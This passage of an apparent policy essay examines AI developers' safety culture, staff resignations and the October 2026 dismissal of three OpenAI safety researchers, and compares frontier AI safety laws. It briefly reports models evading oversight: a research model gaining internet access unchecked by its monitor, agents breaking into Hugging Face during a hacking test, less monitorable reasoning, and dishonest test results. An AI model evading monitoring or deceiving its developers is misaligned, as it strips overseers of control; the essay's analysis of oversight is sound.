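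### What Amodei concedes

Anthropic can act alone on some remedies for the race to the bottom that Amodei described in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. For example, it can give outside evaluators close access to its work whether or not its competitors do the same. But Amodei has made slowing down depend partly on competitors' restraint, and the public agreement among rival leaders that September gave none of them a way to enforce it.

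Anthropic had already reached a similar conclusion in its rewritten policy. It wrote in February that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry was probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would decide which developers had to argue that their systems were safe and whether the arguments were good enough. Williams and Freund thought at the time that Anthropic was doing less to bring about such regulation than its own reasoning called for. Amodei's November call for mandatory testing partly closed that gap.

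## Testimony of staff: resignations, letters and dissent

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most capable models, according to The Indian Express. After resigning, he argued in The Atlantic in October 2026 that the company's culture was broken. A developer's ethos works through people in jobs like his, who decide how hard to press a concern and what to do if managers reject it. They have also seen firsthand decisions that outsiders know about only from company statements.

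In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can object and try to change it from inside, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Exit can weaken voice. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about quality are often the first to move their children elsewhere, so the school loses the people most likely to improve it.

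OpenAI may have had this problem in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the number of staff working on the safety of highly capable future AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April, thought those who left had given up one by one. Jan Leike, the former co-leader of the superalignment team, had long raised his disagreements with OpenAI's leaders before he resigned. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

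Leike then joined Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI. Safety-minded people who resign can therefore move to a rival, where they may do as much good as before. But the developer they leave still has powerful models and now has fewer people willing to object to a launch.

### Robinson's case

Robinson objected mainly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft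 or reactors safe.

One of Robinson's examples was the research model that gained internet access in September. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, although OpenAI had designed it to, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Robinson also cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had warned of a real risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If Christiano is right, Robinson argued, the company can no longer rely on learning from its mistakes.

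OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is strengthening its security, monitoring and work with outside evaluators. Its conduct in 2026 supports the first claim, but the training pauses followed failures, so they also fit Robinson's description of a company that fixes faults after they appear. In its published reply, OpenAI does not address his point about expertise.

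People on both sides of the argument about ethos and enforcement can cite Robinson. He wanted the debate to go beyond "specific rules or new laws" to the culture inside AI companies. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he called for more safety expertise from other fields and new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable models. But he concluded that "stronger incentives for safety" from outside the company were a big part of the solution.

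These views are compatible. A good safety culture may prevent accidents, while outside pressure makes a company take the time to build one. The nuclear industry, which Robinson admires, developed its safety culture under a regulator. He considered staying at OpenAI to fight for change but wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider it. On this account, the staff had the right values but too little time to act on them.

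Robinson also described himself as one of the longest-serving people at OpenAI, after three and a half years there. A company where that counts as long service must teach newcomers its norms quickly, and few of its staff will remember why it adopted its earlier rules, which makes gradual drift harder to notice.

### Different reasons for leaving

| Person | Role | Went public | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
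| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | The difficulty of acting on one's values |
| Zoë Hitzig | Research scientist, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher, Anthropic, and earlier OpenAI | September 2026 | The race to build self-improving AI |
| David Robinson | Safety transparency lead, OpenAI | October 2026 | Trial and error with dangerous systems |

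Hitzig came closest to predicting a broken promise. OpenAI had said it would label advertisements in ChatGPT and keep them from influencing its answers. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she feared the company would not keep these pledges because it was building a business that depended on advertising. In her New York Times essay, she warned that OpenAI could use what people had confided to ChatGPT to influence them in ways nobody yet understands. The mechanism she described could weaken any safety commitment, though her own concern was not catastrophic harm. As revenue from an activity grows, so does the gain from breaking a promise that restricts it.

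Sharma's letter is harder to interpret. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes him as having "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not say specifically why he was leaving, and he also wrote about crises well beyond AI and planned to study poetry. The letter therefore cannot be read with confidence as a protest against Anthropic dropping its pause commitment later that month, even though he had a good view of the company's safeguards. It shows that he felt a conflict between values and pressure, but not that Anthropic had broken any particular commitment.

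Coxon objected to the whole industry. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that he had worked at both of the large mission-led developers and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic could have kept all its promises and still taken part in the race he condemned, so his resignation is weak evidence about whether Anthropic keeps its commitments. But the resignation shows that a believer in AI safety may think those commitments cover too little.

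Many people who share Coxon's fears have stayed. In the same week, Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times. His colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. People who agree about the danger may still disagree about whether they can do more to reduce it by staying. It counts in Anthropic's favour that Hubinger and Thomas were free to say these things while employed there, since dissent from inside can hardly work if staff have to resign before they speak.

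### Asking for outside help

In July 2026, AI company staff appealed to the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and AI companies endorsed it. Employees who believe in their company's mission might want outside help because they doubt that the company will resist commercial pressure. Or they might trust their company but expect less careful rivals to overtake it. Either belief is a reason for external enforcement, but only doubt about their own company would be evidence that its ethos is weak.

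The letter is weaker evidence of dissent because the companies endorsed it. Signing an appeal that one's employer supports takes much less courage than objecting to the employer's next launch. A company also gives up little by endorsing the letter until legislators propose a specific rule that it dislikes. Still, the letter suggests that staff and executives agree that a single developer's good intentions will not be enough. They resemble the willing contributors in laboratory games, who give more when they know that others must give too.

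### Money and silence

Until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed that the promise lasted for life and that staff could not acknowledge that it existed. Shares often made up most of an employee's pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which helped bring the practice to light, and OpenAI then said it would release former staff from these agreements. The silence of people who left before then is weak evidence that they had no concerns, because they may have been protecting their shares.

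The threat of losing shares can discourage employees from criticising their company far more than concern about the share price. Suppose an employee owns shares worth $3 million. If her criticism reduced the company's value by 1%, she would lose $30,000. If it created a 10% chance that the company would cancel her shares, her expected loss would be $300,000. Ending non-disparagement agreements therefore removes an important obstacle to speaking out, though an employee who leaves early may still give up shares she has not yet earned.

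Employees' shares also affect how the public receives their warnings. After Robinson's essay, online commenters complained that people at AI companies raise ethical concerns only once they are rich, and some wanted every departing employee to disclose how many shares they held and had sold. Others replied that in the United States only people with money can afford to speak, which does not make what they say false. Disclosure would be useful because a critic who still owns many shares speaks against her own financial interest. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public-relations firm but wrote that the decision to speak was his alone.

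### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers of telling an outside AI safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Its investigation began after a September article about the model Astra, which reportedly used a design that improved performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with the outside researcher.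 The company fired all three a week later, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The researchers deny leaking information about the designs and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so talking to outsiders was part of his job. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing a manager's email. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация*, she says she was given access for recruitment work and asked the company to remove it afterwards. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the manager immediately.

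OpenAI responded that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. The statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not identify the information or the rules involved, and neither did OpenAI's first statement on the dismissals a week earlier. 爱范儿 reports that Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, objected at the time of the first statement that the company had disclosed too little. He accepted that safety researchers cannot have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but thought the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging such a severe response.

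Some evidence counts against simple retaliation. All three had publicly criticised AI development for weeks while employed. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI also has good reason to protect its designs. Anthropic gives METR's evaluators wide access to its systems but does not let them see its model designs.

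A company that tolerates criticism may still react strongly when staff share information with outsiders, and external enforcement depends on that information. In August, Balesni and colleagues had drafted a proposal that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans could not monitor. Such an agreement would require companies to discuss with other organisations the same kind of design that OpenAI wanted to keep secret. The rule the researchers could have broken and their safety aim may both have been legitimate.

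The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI enforced its rules fairly or used them as a pretext. Either way, the dismissals could discourage dissent. According to *Bí mật đằng sau việc OpenAI sa thải ba nhà nghiên cứu*, on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be understandable when staff do not know what conduct led to the dismissals.

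This case also shows a conflict between two kinds of safety commitment. A developer that promises to protect its models from theft has to watch its own employees, since some thefts would need their help, but the same surveillance can deter an employee from telling an evaluator about a weak safeguard. A whistleblower channel, which lets staff report a problem to someone outside their chain of command, can reduce the conflict by specifying who may receive sensitive information. An internal channel works best if its recipients can act on a report without the chief executive's approval. A channel to a regulator does not depend on the company's goodwill, and some laws now protect staff who use one.

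### How representative are the witnesses?

People who resign and publish their reasons are not a random sample of staff. Those who leave for better pay do not usually write publicly about it, and those who stay may be satisfied, afraid, busy or waiting for their shares. Suppose two developers each have 4,000 employees. At the first, 40 people think the company badly neglects safety, and one in ten of them resigns and publishes a letter. At the second, 2,000 people think so, but only one in 500 of them does the same. Each company produces four letters, although concern is 50 times as common at the second.

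Repeated departures from the same post are somewhat more informative. Gizmodo lists several safety leaders who left OpenAI between May 2024 and July 2026, including Leike, Miles Brundage, Andrea Vallone and Johannes Heidecke. But the list does not show that they left for the same reason, and AI specialists have plenty of other job offers. To interpret the list, one would need to know how often OpenAI's other senior staff leave.

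Interviews can include people who would never publish a letter. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* describes an Atlantic article from May 2025 that drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. The Atlantic reported that Altman had seemed to be trying to get round safety processes shortly before the board dismissed him in 2023. So many interviews make the report harder to dismiss as one person's grievance, although people with a complaint may have been more willing to talk to a journalist.

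In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) examined Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that commercial pressure can leave ethics teams visible but with little influence over decisions, which fits what Robinson and Leike describe. However, Frimpong worked alone from public documents, without interviews or internal records, and chose the companies partly because they had documented controversies or internal dissent. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treated it as an example of the risk. His study helps explain how ethics teams could lose influence, but it cannot show how often they do.

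A confidential survey of all staff would be better evidence, especially if it included people who had recently left. It could ask whether managers' actions match their words, a question in the surveys of ordinary companies that Guiso and colleagues used. It could also ask safety staff whether they had objected to a launch in the past year, whether anyone had answered the objection, and whether they would object again. An outside organisation would need to run the survey and keep individual answers from the employer. OpenAI's staff in particular might doubt a promise of confidentiality from their employer, because it had recently asked their colleagues to unlock their phones.

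## What changes when a commitment becomes law

Until 2026, an AI developer could usually break a voluntary safety promise without breaking the law, so an engineer who discovered that her company had skipped a promised safety test had little to report to the authorities. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) now requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier safety framework. A company that ignores its own framework therefore violates the statute. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union regulates many of the same companies under its AI Act.

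### Four laws compared

| Law | Who is covered | What the law requires | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and earn over $500 million a year | A published framework that the developer follows; a report on each new model; notice of serious incidents within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; only the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
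| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Much the same, but a more detailed framework and notice of incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same | Much the same, with 72 hours' notice of incidents and a yearly audit | An independent auditor, hired by the developer; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
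| EU AI Act | Developers that use at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model they offer in the EU, unless they get a waiver | Risk assessment, safeguards, security and notice of serious incidents | The AI Office of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Companies can meet their duties under the AI Act by following the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies with the Act in some other way (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). Signatories have had to follow the code since August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce it was due to begin only a year later.

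The American laws are milder than their sponsors first proposed. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, which staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said would give a young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators then dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee's *SB 53* (2025). New York reduced its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois revived the audit requirement with an earlier start date, although the Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

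### Consistency without a standard of safety

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased model weights. But according to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A developer can comply with a threshold that no model will reach for years, or with a safeguard that stops only unskilled attackers.

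SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company that discovers a week before a launch that its classifier falls short of its own rule could apparently loosen the rule, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. The law therefore requires developers to follow their own frameworks, but does not require any particular level of safety. It permits changes such as Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment if the company gives its reasons.

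Consistency still has some value. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and xAI had changed their commitments without a clear justification, and a large developer that did this now would risk a penalty. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company can no longer safely claim to follow a procedure it has abandoned.

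A law that punishes developers only for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write fewer rules. A developer that promises ten specific tests and completes nine has broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate testing" has made hardly any commitment it could break. In the inequality M + R + pF ≥ G, the expected penalty pF applies only to commitments that remain in the developer's framework.

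Anthropic may be an example. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for each tier. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' policies and campaigns for stricter ones. She infers that even the most safety-conscious developer responded to the law by minimising its obligations.

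A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic had supported the bill, and a company that wants to experiment with ambitious goals has good reason to keep them in a document where failure is not an offence. If the law had covered every goal, Anthropic might have published fewer of them. The law also still applies to the voluntary policy in part, because it bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could lawfully abandon a voluntary goal, but not pretend to have met it. OpenAI also keeps a separate framework for legal compliance, so the public now has to work out which of a company's promises a court would enforce.

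The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that the lack of fixed standards is a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to specify the best safeguards. Gallagher thinks Ball is probably right about legislators but does not accept that companies should therefore write the rules themselves. In American accounting, a specialist nonprofit writes the standards, auditors apply them and a federal regulator oversees the system, so no company writes the rules for its own audit. AI has no equivalent standard-setter yet. DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposal for the federal government to license organisations that would verify developers' safety, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study the idea.

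The EU code goes further towards a minimum standard. A signatory's security goal must include protection against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, whereas Anthropic was free to exclude sophisticated insiders from its own ASL-3 standard in 2025. The code also calls for independent evaluators to test most new models and recommends giving them at least 20 business days; some testers of OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week. Much of the code still depends on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", and a developer can skip the outside evaluators if its model counts as safer than an earlier one or similarly safe.

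Before the Commission orders a company to act, it can open a formal dialogue. If the company offers commitments to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A developer could not then drop a commitment simply by revising its policy, as several have done with their pause commitments.

### What a penalty is worth

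A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion would take in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, in about 13 minutes. A company just above the American threshold of $500 million would need about 17 and a half hours, so fixed penalties are smallest, relative to revenue, for the largest developers. An EU fine of 3% of turnover would cost the first developer $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

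Repeated violations raise the total fine, but slowly. Ten violations could cost up to $10 million in California and $28 million in New York or Illinois. California would have to prove 1,200 violations to match the largest European fine.

To deter a developer, these penalties have to outweigh the gain from breaking a commitment. Suppose keeping a commitment meant a six-week delay that cost the same developer 5% of its revenue over those weeks, or about $230 million. Even if California were certain to catch and fine the developer, the penalty would offset less than 0.5% of the gain from breaking the commitment, so ethos and concern for reputation would have to supply almost all the restraint. A fine of $1.2 billion would be enough to deter the developer on its own if the chance of paying it were above about 19%.

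But the Commission would rarely impose the maximum. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the fine to be proportionate and to take into account how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. A fine of $120 million, a tenth of the maximum, would be less than the gain in this example even if the fine were certain. The American penalties are smaller still, and they resemble the token fines that seem most likely to crowd out a sense of obligation.

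A finding of breach would have other consequences. Investigators could obtain internal messages that embarrass the company, and business customers might reconsider their contracts. SB 53 leaves developers' other legal duties in place, so an injured person could still sue and might use the finding as evidence. Investors could react too. Gallagher gives OpenAI's value as $730 billion, so a 1% fall would cost its shareholders $7.3 billion, 7,300 times the Californian penalty. But investors may care more about growth than a broken safety rule, as the demand for Anthropic's shares suggests.

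Developers probably have most reason to fear the European Commission's power to request that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which its *Article 93* sets out. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. If Europe supplied a fifth of the developer's $40 billion annual revenue, each week without European sales would cost about $150 million, and eight weeks would cost more than the maximum fine. A regulator with this kind of power backs the nuclear industry's self-regulation.

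The American state laws have no comparable provision for unsafe models. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers details such as the company's owners and contacts. A developer with a current statement could still release a dangerous model, and the attorney general would have to seek a penalty afterwards.

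The laws also do little to reassure a cautious developer about its rivals. Each company must follow its own framework, so a developer with strict rules may have to wait while a competitor with looser ones legally launches. The strict developer would still gain as much as before by breaking its rules, whereas a common minimum standard would reduce that gain.

### The first disputes

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 was an early test of SB 53. It was the first model OpenAI classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the Preparedness Framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the wording "ambiguous"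 and said it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also act independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.

Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. If they are right, and if the Preparedness Framework was the document that bound OpenAI under SB 53, the release may have broken the law. The law's good-faith exception would not settle the matter, because it covers mistaken statements, not failures to follow the framework. But OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence, and by the time a court decided what it meant, customers would have been using the model for months. A clearer rule would have been easier to enforce, which gives a cautious company lawyer another reason to avoid writing one.

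Google's dispute was over what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026 it released an update of Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further tests by Google had confirmed the update was safe.

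A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already using this newer model, in which case the public had access to it for seven days before the report appeared. SB 53 requires a report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. But developers describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is large enough to require a report, so Google has some control over when it must publish one.

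xAI's conduct shows both what the law might have achieved and how a developer could have avoided it. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. Under the present law, xAI would have had to defend that reading to the attorney general, or write the exception into its framework beforehand.

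These are a campaign group's allegations, not court findings, and the companies dispute some of them. Outsiders will also find it hard to learn what officials know. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027. New York's summaries will start a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

Those reports may leave out many alarming events. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights or a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, they caused no known injuries, so OpenAI's duty to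 report would probably have depended on whether the break-in met the conditions for deception. The EU code requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if no one is injured.

European officials can ask for more than companies report. Under the power described in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may demand documents and information by a deadline. It may also fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers. A request could establish, for example, which model a product was running. By the end of 2026, the Commission would have had this power for only a few months, so the European record is even shorter than California's.

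The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI developers, which an official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026, does not depend on these laws. A consumer-protection agency can act when a company misleads its customers, including about safety. A company that breaks a public promise could therefore face a penalty even where no AI statute covers it, though an inquiry is only an early step and may not lead to one.

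That same month, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The auditor resembles the one Illinois will require, but no court can enforce the accord. A company that ignored its auditor would lose goodwill and perhaps political favour. The accord could still help if it produced audits before 2028, when the Illinois requirement begins. It would be a poor substitute for the state laws, which the administration wants Congress to override.

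### When nobody inside cares

Even a strict law depends on the people who carry it out. David Manheim, a researcher who studies safety culture in AI, argues that most safety measures turn into box-ticking if people do not care about safety, and that companies which do not care will evade regulation or make it useless. He cites fraudulent companies that undergo audits and carmakers that cheat on emissions tests. He thinks audits and standards help people succeed when they do care.

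This could happen under SB 53. Two testers at different companies might each have a day to try to get a model to help with a cyberattack. One tries the standard list of requests and stops. The other notices an odd answer, changes her approach and keeps going until the evening. If neither succeeds, both write that they found no dangerous ability, and both companies can publish truthful reports. A regulator could require a minimum number of hours or a particular method, but a rule could not make the first tester curious enough to pursue an odd answer.

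Regulators may also lack the knowledge to tell the two reports apart. In California, incident reports go to an office that mainly prepares for emergencies such as earthquakes and fires, and New York has placed its new office in a department that supervises banks and insurers. Even the FAA, which has long experience with aircraft, relied heavily on Boeing's own staff.

Regulators never learn about some of what developers do. Developers use powerful models internally before release, and SB 53 requires them to send the state only summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from this use. The summaries are due every three months, though developers can propose a different schedule. An official who reads a summary in April will not know that in February a manager told a worried engineer to wait until after the launch.

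But Manheim's argument does not imply that ethos can replace enforcement. His examples are companies that had no intention of behaving well, and we know about them because someone caught them. A good culture would have made the investigators' work easier, but regulators could not have counted on these companies to develop one. He also explains why such a culture is hard to build in AI. People disagree about the risks, and the harm is often rare, lies in the future and falls on outsiders, so staff see few reminders of it in their daily work. These are reasons to expect ethos to be weak where the public most needs it.

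### Evaluators, auditors and witnesses

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside a developer, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic has such an arrangement with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Because embedded evaluators are present while decisions are still open, they can see whether a tester gave up early or a manager set aside an objection. They also bring expertise that a new government office may lack. The flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring suggest that capable outsiders notice problems staff have missed.

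The developer decides what outside evaluators may see, and under a voluntary arrangement it can end their access. Evaluators who hope to be invited back may also soften their criticism. A law could reduce these problems by guaranteeing access and requiring evaluators to tell a regulator about serious breaches. EU law already provides part of this. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it, including its source code, without the developer's invitation.

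Illinois relies on auditors instead. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, sets detailed rules on their independence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. The audit must also assess whether the developer has given senior staff enough power to implement the rules, which is close to examining culture.

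An annual audit will come late in an industry where OpenAI released two versions of its flagship model within three months. It will also mainly check whether the company followed its own procedures, as certification does in the chemical industry. Audits would achieve more if they tested safeguards against a standard the developer had not written. Even so, a published report that lists each failure to comply would give attorneys general, customers and insurers information they now lack.

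Evaluators and auditors can't be in every meeting, so much will still depend on staff. SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling the most serious risks when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Wilson Sonsini points out that she can bring the case herself and recover her legal fees.

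The whistleblower protection is most valuable when combined with the duty to follow the framework, because an employee who reports a broken commitment is now reporting a violation of law. But if her company removes the commitment from its framework, she loses that ground for complaint and must instead show that the danger is specific and substantial. A framework with few commitments therefore gives the attorney general less to enforce and employees fewer grounds for protected reports.

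The protected channels for reporting are also narrow. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had been in contact with an outside safety researcher, and SB 53's special protection does not cover disclosures to such a person. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper, and California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53's. If a METR evaluator embedded at a developer sees it break its framework, she may therefore have less protection than the developer's own engineers, and her freedom to report the breach may depend on a contract that the developer helped to write.
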